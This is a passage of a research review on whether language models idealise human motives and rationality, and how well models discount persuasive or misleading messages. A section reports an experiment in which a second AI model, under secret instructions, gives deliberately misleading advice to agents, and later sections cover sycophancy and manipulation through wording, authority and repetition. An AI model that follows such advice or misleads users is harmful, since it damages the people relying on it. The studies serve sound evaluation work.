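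Language models now write some publicity. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024. Their statistical method estimates the share of text across a whole collection that a language model wrote or substantially changed, but does not classify individual documents. On the distribution service Newswire, the estimate reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was still 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire it levelled off at about 16%. The method also wrongly attributed 2% to 3% of the text from before ChatGPT's release to language models, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

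The levelling off may mean that most companies willing to use the technology had already started. It may also mean that text from newer models was harder to detect, in which case the real share kept growing. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether companies now publish more press releases because they are cheaper to write.

Even if models wrote a quarter of all organisational news, that would be less than 1% of WebOrganizer's corpus. The more important effect could be that publicity reveals less about what people want. A press officer who asks a model to draft an announcement gets a draft based on what the model learned about appealing to readers, partly from older press releases. The draft may then depend less on what the company knows about its customers. This would lower the slope described earlier, which links what publicity shows to what people want, and make the slant harder to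 reverse. This is plausible, but Liang and colleagues did not test it.

Language models also shape text that is more candid than marketing. Liang and colleagues estimate that by August 2024, models had written or reworked about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. A complaint about a bank charge still shows what the customer objects to, but a model may have affected which grievances get the most emphasis.

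### Images and video

Aspirational media consist largely of pictures and video, for which there is the least evidence. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits CommonPool, a large collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, but it examines whether website owners consented to the use of their material, not what the images show. In a sample of about 1.1 million items from 50 major web domains, owners barred AI crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot more often than Google's image search crawler. Many also barred Common Crawl's crawler, probably after it had archived their pages.

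No one seems to have published a count of how many images or videos in such collections come from advertisers, shops or influencers. The share could well be higher than in text, because online shops publish photographs of nearly everything they sell, usually with a caption. Researchers could make a first estimate by applying WebOrganizer's labels to the page each image came from, though this would miss paid posts that look like ordinary snapshots.

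## Experiments on whether language models idealise people

Audits of training text show what a language model could have learned about people. Researchers test what it did learn by asking it about people and comparing its answers with a standard: the model's own estimate of the average person, real people's judgments or survey answers, or the choices people made. Only records of choices come close to showing what people actually want, and most of the experiments use a weaker standard.

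### Averages, ideals and samples

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024), Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading model, about everyday quantities such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. For each quantity, they asked for the average, the ideal and a sample (a single value meant to represent one person). They asked each question in a separate conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

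They then checked whether the sample fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. With $A$ for the average, $I$ for the ideal and $S$ for the sample, their measure of the shift is

$$\alpha = (A - S) \times \text{sign}(A - I)$$

The sign is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so $\alpha$ is positive whenever the sample is shifted from the average towards the ideal. For television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25, which is a small shift of 0.11 towards the ideal.

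The original test used 36 quantities from an earlier experiment on people, and 24 of the samples moved towards the ideal. If each sample were equally likely to fall on either side, a count of 24 or more would occur 3.3% of the time. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles that probability to 6.5%. Some of the samples are also very odd.

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's sample |
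|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 1,859 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144 | 30 | 3.1 | 59 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 67% | 0% | 3.4% | 19.5% |
| People in a city who drive drunk | 1.4% | 0% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-4's samples for 25 of the 36 quantities lie between 2 and 4. GPT-4 also put the ideal at exactly zero for 19 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and sugary drinks, so a habit of giving small numbers would often look like a shift towards the ideal. Judged against the published averages and ideals, a program that answered 3 to every question would fall on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did.

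Only six quantities had an ideal above the average, and they support this suspicion. The samples moved upwards for just two of them, cups of coffee and loads of laundry. GPT-4 had put both averages at about 2, so any number near 3 would have counted as a move towards the ideal. For exercise, sleep, and fruit and vegetables, the samples moved away from the ideal.

Lopsided distributions can also make an accurate model seem to idealise people. Suppose nine people out of ten get no parking tickets in a year and the tenth gets 20. The average is 2 and the ideal is 0, so a model that sampled from these ten people with perfect accuracy would land on the ideal side of the average nine times out of ten. Many bad habits are probably distributed this way, with most people doing a little and a few doing a great deal.

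The later version of the paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), extends the test to 500 quantities in ten domains and asks for the sample in plainer words. Of the 444 quantities that gave a usable result, 304 samples (68%) fell on the ideal side, far more than chance would produce. But testing more quantities reduces only the effect of chance. A preference for small numbers or a lopsided distribution would bias a test of 500 quantities in the same way as a test of 36.

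The same applies to a medical example in the later version. GPT-4, in the role of a doctor, estimated how many weeks patients with various symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of the ideal, and the ideal was shorter than the average in 30 of the 35. A tendency to give low numbers could produce this result even if the ideal had no influence, although a hospital that relied on the estimates would be too optimistic either way.

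None of these comparisons uses data on people's actual behaviour. GPT-4's averages were its own estimates, and they weren't consistently more flattering than people's guesses. It put cheating in exams at 67%, while people's average guess was 33%, but it put drunk driving at 1.4%, while people guessed 11%.

### An invented hobby

An experiment with a fictional hobby called "glubbing" avoids these difficulties. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 45, each with a grade from A+ to D−. Grades rose with hours in one version, fell with hours in another, and were best near the mean in a control version. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours, and repeated each version 100 times.

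| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly in every version, so it had not misread the list, but its samples differed by ten hours between the versions whose grades favoured high figures and those whose grades favoured low ones. A bias towards small numbers can't explain this difference, because only the grades had changed. The distribution is also symmetrical, so accurate samples would fall above and below the average equally often. Leaving out the grades or assigning them at random did not shift the samples significantly.

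The effect was much stronger downwards than upwards in this case, but not in general. When the mean was 445, the samples rose to 489 if high values were graded well and fell only to 442 if low values were. Telling GPT-4 not to favour the better-graded values did not remove the effect.

People behave similarly. In an experiment by the psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues, 1,200 participants saw amounts of an invented activity, each with a grade, and reported the first number that came to mind. Their answers moved towards the amounts with better grades. A model could have learned this tendency from ordinary human writing, even without advertising.

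The grades may also have worked as a hint, since someone asked to pick a sample from a graded list might reasonably assume that a good one is wanted. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 mixed how common something is with how good it is when a prompt supplied both, but it does not show which ideals the model had learned in training. This mixing still matters for a value learner because a lot of text contains both kinds of information. For example, an article about exercise often reports how much people do alongside how much they should do.

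### The motives of a whistleblower

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story from earlier research on people's reactions to whistleblowers. A doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and then either stays silent or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate, from 1 to 6, how far each of four motives explains the doctor's behaviour: duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague.

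Wu and Shi compared human ratings with those of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated the wish to harm about half a point to a point lower. Four recent Claude models differed from people in the same direction on all three motives, as did five models from other developers that Wu and Shi had tested earlier.

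The models were more accurate about differences between cases than about absolute levels, as advertisements also seem to be. For example, people and Gemma both gave the highest hostility ratings to the doctor who went to the newspaper.

Gemma rated the doctor who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, including duty (0.37 points lower) and concern for others (0.85 points lower). On concern for others, the gap between its ratings of a doctor who reports fraud and one who keeps quiet was therefore 1.7 to 2 points wider than the gap in human ratings. So Gemma gives people who do the right thing more credit for good motives than human raters do, and gives people who don't less credit.

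Listing hostility as a possible motive on a rating scale may prompt people to consider it, so Wu and Shi also looked at explanations in people's own words. In the earlier research, 201 people read about an insurance employee who learned that colleagues were misleading customers, then wrote why the employee reported it or kept quiet. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of the answers, depending on what the employee did, mentioned a hostile motive such as revenge. Gemma completed a sentence about the employee's motives 100 times for each version of the story, and 0 to 1% of its completions mentioned a hostile motive.

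Gemma could produce hostile explanations when the story supplied a reason. After Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55% to 93% of the completions mentioned hostility. An irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair left the figure at 7% or less. Gemma seems to lack the human readiness to suspect malice without being given a reason.

The experiments show that models judge the motives of the doctor and the employee more kindly than people do, but the human readers may be too cynical. Both characters are fictional, so no record of their true motives exists. To show that the models are wrong about whistleblowers, researchers would need evidence about real ones.

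### What the network encodes and what it reports

A model could give hostility low ratings because it hardly represents the motive internally, or because it has been trained to leave such accusations out of its answers. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish between these explanations using linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from a network's internal activity.

They wrote 70 short accounts of everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the person's stated motive, and trained one probe for each motive. They then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to produce its rating. To make the two measures comparable, they put both on a scale where 1 is the level for accounts that state the motive and 0 the level for accounts that state its opposite. These are the results for a doctor who reports the fraud to the authorities:

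| Motive | Internal reading | Rating given |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings for self-interest and the wish to harm did not differ significantly from the internal signal for those motives. These ratings are low because the internal signal is weak, not because something suppresses it before Gemma gives a rating. For duty and concern for others, the ratings are much higher than the internal signal. Gemma rated duty higher for this doctor than for the everyday accounts that name duty as the motive.

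The two kinds of error probably need different corrections. A developer could reduce an inflated rating by calibrating it against human answers. Calibration would also raise a low hostility score, but the score would then describe something the model barely represents, as already happens with duty.

Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal activity directly. Pushing it towards either of the unkind motives raised the ratings for both to the human level, which suggests that the probes had found something the model uses. The same push also raised the rating for concern for others, which was already above the human level. No single adjustment made all four ratings match people's.

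A probe reading near zero means little signal in the direction the probe measures, but the network might encode hostility in some other way. The internal results also come from only one model, with 12 billion parameters. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but outsiders can't inspect their internal activity, so the reasons for their ratings could be different.

### Predicting what people will choose

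Real choices are a better standard than ratings of fictional people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In a classic theory of rational choice, people always take the gamble with the higher expected value.

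People's actual choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94. When they asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

The prompt accounts for much of this result. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with expected value at only 0.28. A model that reasons about a gamble will usually calculate its expected value, and may then give the result as its prediction. Reasoning also raised the correlation with people's real choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Newer models often reason before they answer, so the step-by-step condition is more relevant today, although these figures don't measure how well current models do.

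Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. They showed models 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked which choices gave stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. In earlier research, people had interpreted such choices as if they were almost perfectly rational, even though people's choices often aren't.

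A model could therefore have learned to overestimate people's rationality from the way people describe one another. Liu and colleagues suggest it could also have learned this because writers and editors remove mistakes from books, news articles and blog posts before publication. They did not test either explanation.

A value learner with this assumption would misread some choices badly. For example, it would treat a gym contract as a sound forecast of attendance, an inference that DellaVigna and Malmendier warn against. It would often form a flattering picture of people, even though the error has nothing to do with virtue, because it would treat their mistakes as evidence of ambitious goals.

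Some research tests how models themselves make decisions. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models questionnaires and games designed for people. Larger models generally scored as more rational, and groups of models cooperated more and varied less than groups of people. A model that behaves this way could still predict human behaviour accurately, so the results matter most where someone uses a model's own decisions as a substitute for those of customers or voters.

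### Describing a population and imitating its members

To simulate a population, researchers often give a language model many short descriptions of people, ask it a survey question for each one, and treat the reply as that person's answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a basic problem with this method.

GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time. But when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the same distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%, so it had the right information but did not reproduce it across separate answers.

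They then used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They measured error as the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the results to match the real ones. Simulating 100 people one at a time gave an error of 0.46, while asking the model to estimate the whole distribution of answers in one reply gave 0.22. Basing the simulated people on each survey's actual respondents did not help. Varying the question wording and the order of the options reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36.

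A simulated population can look idealised simply because the model always gives the most common answer. If 70% of people would claim that they try to eat healthily, everyone in the simulated population will. The same effect can also make people look worse. If 70% of people admit to swearing every day, the model will produce a population in which everyone does.

The two errors differ in which answers the model exaggerates. A model that collapses to the most common answer exaggerates majorities, whether or not the majority answer is admirable. A model that idealises people should overstate admirable answers even when only a minority gives them. Jang and colleagues did not measure whether the errors in the Pew results were flattering, so their findings can't show which of the two is happening.

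Collapse alone can't explain the glubbing result, because a model that always gave the most common number would have given about 45 hours in every version, whatever the grades. However, both experiments found that a model can report a distribution correctly and still produce samples that misrepresent it. Asking a model for proportions is therefore a better way to learn what people are like than asking it for a typical person.

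Surveys are also an imperfect standard because respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, which is known as social desirability bias. A model that reproduced those answers exactly would score perfectly, even though it had reproduced the bias too. Records of purchases or attendance would be a better check on simulated customers, because what customers do matters more there than what they tell an interviewer.

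### What might cause the idealisation

A language model might describe people flatteringly because its pretraining text includes marketing and publicity, because that text includes moralising material such as health advice and sermons, or because post-training rewarded pleasant answers. The wording of a prompt can also make a model seem to idealise people when it has no general tendency to do so.

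The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the tuned version made from it. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, made this comparison for six open models that simulated people's attitudes. Sivaprasad and colleagues ran their larger test on five pairs of Llama models. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side of the average.

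| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

The base versions average 62% and the tuned versions 69%. Chance would give 50%, so about two-thirds of the excess is present before post-training begins. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that pretraining produces most of the shift and post-training adds to it. Sivaprasad and colleagues tentatively draw the same conclusion, but write that the origin of the shift needs more research.

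However, the figures may have causes other than idealisation. If a distribution is lopsided, even an accurate sampler would land on the ideal side more than half the time, and base models may also tend to give small numbers. The increase after tuning could arise because tuning makes a model more likely to repeat its most common answer. The glubbing experiment would allow a fairer comparison because the researchers know the true distribution and can change only the ideal.

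Jang and colleagues have better evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. They tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, on five simple distributions. The average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages of post-training. Extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. A Qwen model with extensive additional pretraining for programming had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the tuned version of the same base.

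Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, also found that this kind of tuning reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. Human raters may be partly responsible. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters consistently preferred familiar, typical responses. But the effect doesn't require ratings, since Jang and colleagues also found it in a Mistral model that, according to its developer, was tuned only on example answers.

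Narrower answers aren't necessarily more flattering. Post-training would idealise people only if raters or example answers favoured pleasant accounts of them as well as typical ones. That is plausible, because an assistant that accuses people of bad motives without evidence is unpleasant to use and sometimes unfair. Such training might explain Gemma's inflated ratings for duty and concern for others.

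Wu and Shi could not confirm this, because the base version of Gemma barely used the rating scale. Its ratings for accounts that stated a motive and accounts that stated the opposite differed by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for the tuned version. But the base model's internal readings for hostility were informative, and they were no higher than the tuned model's. This counts against the idea that pretraining gave Gemma a strong tendency to suspect malice that post-training removed.

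Base models are also becoming less reliable as evidence of how humans write. Liang and colleagues found that people now use language models to help write press releases and other public text, so a recent base model has probably learned from the output of older tuned models. A tendency to flatter that began in post-training could then pass to later models through their pretraining data.

GPT-4's ideals give some evidence about which kind of text shaped them. Its ideal person has no sugary drinks, never swears, eats 2,000 calories a day and spends half an hour a day on social media. Health leaflets and etiquette guides promote ideals like these. A soft-drink company shows people enjoying its drinks, and a social media company has no reason to recommend half an hour a day. If advertisements had shaped these answers, the ideal would probably involve more consumption.

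The whistleblower results also fit moralising text better than marketing. Stories with a moral tend to reward the person who speaks up and condemn the one who looks away, and Gemma's ratings of the two doctors differed in that direction. Advertisers seldom write about insurance fraud. However, moralising text can also be meant to persuade, as in a campaign against drunk driving, so the evidence counts mainly against commercial persuasion as the source of these results.

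The experiments scarcely touch the subjects where marketing should affect models most, so they don't show that its effect is small. They cover swearing, gambles and fraud, but not why people buy cars or what they hope for from a holiday. They also mostly measure how good or sensible people seem, while advertisements are more likely to distort how much people seem to want things. No one has yet published a direct comparison of models trained with and without marketing text.

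The possible causes should produce different errors on questions closer to the car example. Researchers could ask base and tuned models what proportion of buyers want a car for adventure, a face cream for beauty or a gym membership for fitness, and compare the answers with good evidence about buyers. If marketing is the main cause, base models should already overstate the wants that advertisers favour, and the error should be greatest for heavily promoted products. If moralising text is the main cause, the models should overstate sensible reasons, such as safety and thrift, even though advertisements show adventure. If post-training is the main cause, the error should be small in base models and appear in the tuned versions, including on subjects that are rarely advertised. If the prompt is the cause, the error should change or disappear when researchers reword the question.

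## How well people and models discount persuasive messages

A learner that recognises a sales pitch and adjusts for it can avoid being misled by advertising. Motivational vigilance means adjusting how much one believes a message based on the speaker's intentions and incentives. People practise it all their lives on salesmen, politicians and one another, so they are a natural benchmark for language models.

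### How people cope with advertising

In 1994, the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. In their account, people gradually learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. For example, a shopper who reads that an offer ends tonight may suspect that the deadline exists only to rush the decision.

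This defence depends on noticing the attempt to persuade, and aspirational media often contain no obvious attempt. O'Guinn and another marketing researcher, L. J. Shrum, reported in 1997 that heavy television viewers overestimated how common affluent goods are. A drama set in a house with a swimming pool contains no claim about how many people own pools, so viewers have nothing to doubt. They may still come to overestimate how common pools are, much as a learner does when it counts themes in text.

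Television probably has a small effect on viewers' beliefs. A meta-analysis of five decades of research found an average correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and beliefs, so differences in viewing accounted for about 1% of the variation in beliefs. As with Pollay and Gallagher's heavy media users, we can't tell from this correlation how much of that variation television caused, because heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in age, income and time spent at home.

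Experiments are better at establishing cause. In *Inducing Value-Congruent Behavior Through Advertising*, Defever, Pandelaere and Roe asked 94 students in Belgium to rate the design of ten print advertisements. One group's advertisements promoted independence, with slogans such as "Play your own game", and the other group's promoted security. About five minutes later, the students made a series of hypothetical choices, such as one between a secure job and a job with more freedom. In the five choices that set independence or pleasure against security or tradition, the first group chose independence or pleasure 2.6 times on average, and the second group did so 1.7 times.

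The researchers then offered each student a chocolate bar from one of two bowls. They had left more empty wrappers in one bowl to make its bars look more popular. Among the students who had seen the independence advertisements, 65% chose the bar that looked less popular, compared with 42% of those who had seen the security advertisements.

In a second experiment, the advertisements promoted either achievement or kindness. Students who saw the achievement advertisements kept working on a word puzzle about two and a half minutes longer. Of those who saw the kindness advertisements, 64% asked for information about giving blood, compared with 16% of the other group.

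Students who thought advertising was informative and good for the economy followed the advertised values more closely. Those who thought it was manipulative were less interested in giving blood after the kindness advertisements, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. But their distrust did not significantly affect how long they worked on the puzzle after the achievement advertisements.

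Neither experiment included a group that saw no value-laden advertisements, so it is unclear which set of advertisements changed behaviour. A jump from 16% to 64% is surprisingly large for five print advertisements, and many similar experiments on priming, in which a brief cue changes later behaviour, have failed to replicate, so this effect may not hold up either. If it does, advertising could briefly alter choices that have nothing to do with the product, which matters for an AI system that learns preferences from choices.

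### Advice, spying and commissions

Wu and colleagues tested the motivational vigilance of language models in three experiments, using the rational model of advice described earlier as their main standard. In the first, they tested whether models distinguish what someone chooses to tell them from what they happen to find out.

Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in pictures. The first player had easy pictures, and the second had hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player saw either the first player's advice or the first player's real answer, which the second had supposedly "spied". A spied answer deserves more weight, especially when the players are rivals, because the first player had no chance to tailor it to an audience.

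GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the rewards encouraged cooperation. Asking them to reason step by step made them rely more on both kinds of information. In three of four cases they then moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Some extra reliance may have been sensible, because the models' first guesses were right 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

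The second experiment used recommendations in finance, housing and medicine from 16 speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four levels of incentive. In separate conversations, Wu and colleagues asked each model how good the recommended option was, how much it trusted each speaker and how strong each incentive was. They entered the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model, which calculated how much each speaker should have influenced a listener with those beliefs. They then compared this with each speaker's actual influence.

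| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The top four large models did well. Small models did worse, as did o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model itself received the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

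The correlations with the rational model measure internal consistency. An AI model that treated salesmen as no less trustworthy than close friends could still score highly if its product ratings followed from that trust. As in the study of social network profiles, a correlation would also miss ratings that were all too high by the same amount. The comparison with people is a partial check for misplaced trust, since a model that judged trustworthiness very differently from people would probably not reach a correlation of 0.94 with their judgments.

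### Sponsored videos

The third experiment used real advertising instead of these simple scenarios. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, in which the channel promotes a product for a sponsor. They removed brand and product names so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel cared about its viewers' wellbeing.

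The correlations with the rational model fell to an average of 0.06, ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 across the three models and four ways of asking. So the models' opinions of a product were almost unrelated to their opinions of the person selling it.

Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt, asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The average correlation reached 0.18, and the highest, for GPT-4o, was 0.31. General warnings about bias helped less.

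People seem to benefit from similar reminders. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present an issue selectively. A more specific version also named the side the chatbot had instructions to promote.

Long transcripts appear to distract the models. With the reminder, the correlation in one version of the test with GPT-4o was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter. The correlation was also higher for the shortest quarter in most other versions, though in two of the 12 both correlations were zero.

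The low scores may have causes other than gullibility. The rational model includes only trust and incentives, but a transcript also describes the product, and a model could reasonably rate a sturdy rucksack above a dubious supplement whoever was selling them. Every speaker in the transcripts was promoting something for a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than they did among the 16 invented speakers, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. People might not score highly on this test either. Still, the reminder raised the correlations, which could not have happened if the models had already been making full use of the speakers' motives.

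All three experiments concern whether a listener should believe a claim or recommendation, whereas a system learning human values observes messages meant for other people. A model might rightly doubt what an advertisement says about an off-road car, yet still conclude from it that most buyers want to drive on mountain tracks. Wu and colleagues did not test whether models question what an advertisement implies about its audience.

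### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the three experiments to language teaching, but used models from the same period. It reports that a prompt explaining how to consider a teacher's intentions brought the models' judgments very close to people's, with a correlation of 0.96. This is weak evidence, because the prompt described the reasoning that the experiments were meant to test. The paper also counts it as a success that models changed their confidence less after a teacher's deliberate correction than after a remark overheard by chance, although a learner usually has good reason to take the correction more seriously.

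*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that required action. In one, the model had to choose the best offer among real online listings for items such as cars and phones, while avoiding a real scam listing that the site had later removed. The other tasks were finding a safe download among malicious websites and choosing a code change that fixed a security flaw. A second AI model, which knew the right answer, gave advice under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

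Without advice, the models succeeded in about 71% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice lowered it to about 31%. In the shopping task, harmful advice cut success by 46 percentage points. Models that did well without advice were not significantly better at resisting harmful advice.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate each advised action, before acting, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). On average, every model rated harmful advice negatively and helpful advice positively. So the models could often tell that the advice was bad, but did not use that judgment when they chose what to do. The researchers built a program that uses these ratings to update an estimate of the adviser's usefulness and decide when to ignore the advice. It helped restore the success rate under harmful advice while keeping most of the benefit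 of good advice.

The experiment covers only 24 tasks, and a persuasive adviser who knows all the answers is harder to resist than most advertisements. But a gap between recognising an intention and acting on it also appears in less adversarial settings. A model's internal activity can indicate whether someone who shares a finished project wants recognition or criticism, even if the model criticises the project either way.

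In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, but not at giving more weight to reliable sources. Across all the models, how far a source changed a model's beliefs had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

When models had to rate each source's reliability first, the changes in their beliefs correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only at 0.09 with the independent measure of reliability. The models partly acted on their opinions of the sources, but those opinions were poor. Reasonable caution may also explain part of the low correlation, because the models had only a user's word that the source had made the claim.

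Newer models have become better at spotting false claims, but the evidence doesn't show a matching improvement in how they treat the people who make those claims. The second skill is more important for a value learner, because advertisers can mislead by choosing which facts to include, without making any false claim.

### Wording, authority and repetition

Advertisers choose their wording carefully, and some kinds of wording influence models more than others. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of 3,462 false statements in 19 ways. To test a statement such as "The capital of France is London", they put one version in the prompt and asked whether London was the capital, then asked the same about Paris. They counted a model as following the prompt only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. They excluded facts the model did not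 already know.

Commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and sentences phrased as if for a child were significantly more effective than average. Questions, hedged statements and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") were less effective. Advertising commonly uses commands, emotional appeals and expert endorsements, so the results suggest that typical advertising copy would influence these models more than a friend's hesitant opinion would.

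However, "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more effective versions. A model that answers yes after this may just be going along with the supposition, and one that answers yes after "Remember that..." may be obeying an instruction. The test can't distinguish either of these from belief. The models were also fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters. In two of the three model families, larger models followed the false statements less often, and further training to follow instructions usually had the same effect.

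The apparent source of a claim also affects whether models accept it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopted a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user merely said they believed it. Giving weight to such a source is sensible if it is real, but an advertiser can easily write "experts agree" without having any experts to cite.

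Repetition can undo a model's preference for more credible sources. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes experiments by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media when their claims conflicted. The preference reversed once the less credible source had repeated its claim several times. A system that searches the web for what people want from a car could run into this problem, because a manufacturer's slogan may appear on dozens of dealers' pages.

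Telling a model which source to ignore only partly works. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a topic from two sources and were told to disregard the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the other source still influenced 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Discounting during training

In all these experiments the message is in the prompt, where the model can take its wording and source into account. In pretraining, the model adjusts its weights a little after each batch of text, and when someone later asks what car buyers want, the advertisements it learned from are not in the prompt. The model can discount them only if training left their claims with less influence or stored the claims with some trace of their source. People have a related weakness, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. A message from a distrusted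 source can become more persuasive over time, apparently because people remember the message better than their reason for doubting it.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a model can learn to discount a source during training. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a language model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with separate questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random letter strings, which acted as the name of its source. Statements from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, and those from the second never did.

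In a second stage, the model read new statements from both sources, without any questions and answers that could reveal which were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the previously reliable source. The model had learned to absorb more from that source without being told to. The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

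Trust in a source could also override the evidence. When the more reliable source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that source's occasional false statements more than the less reliable source's true ones.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias stood for, however, the model did better on statements from a completely new source than on those from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. They used only artificial data, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of discounting, but it does not show that pretraining on the web does.

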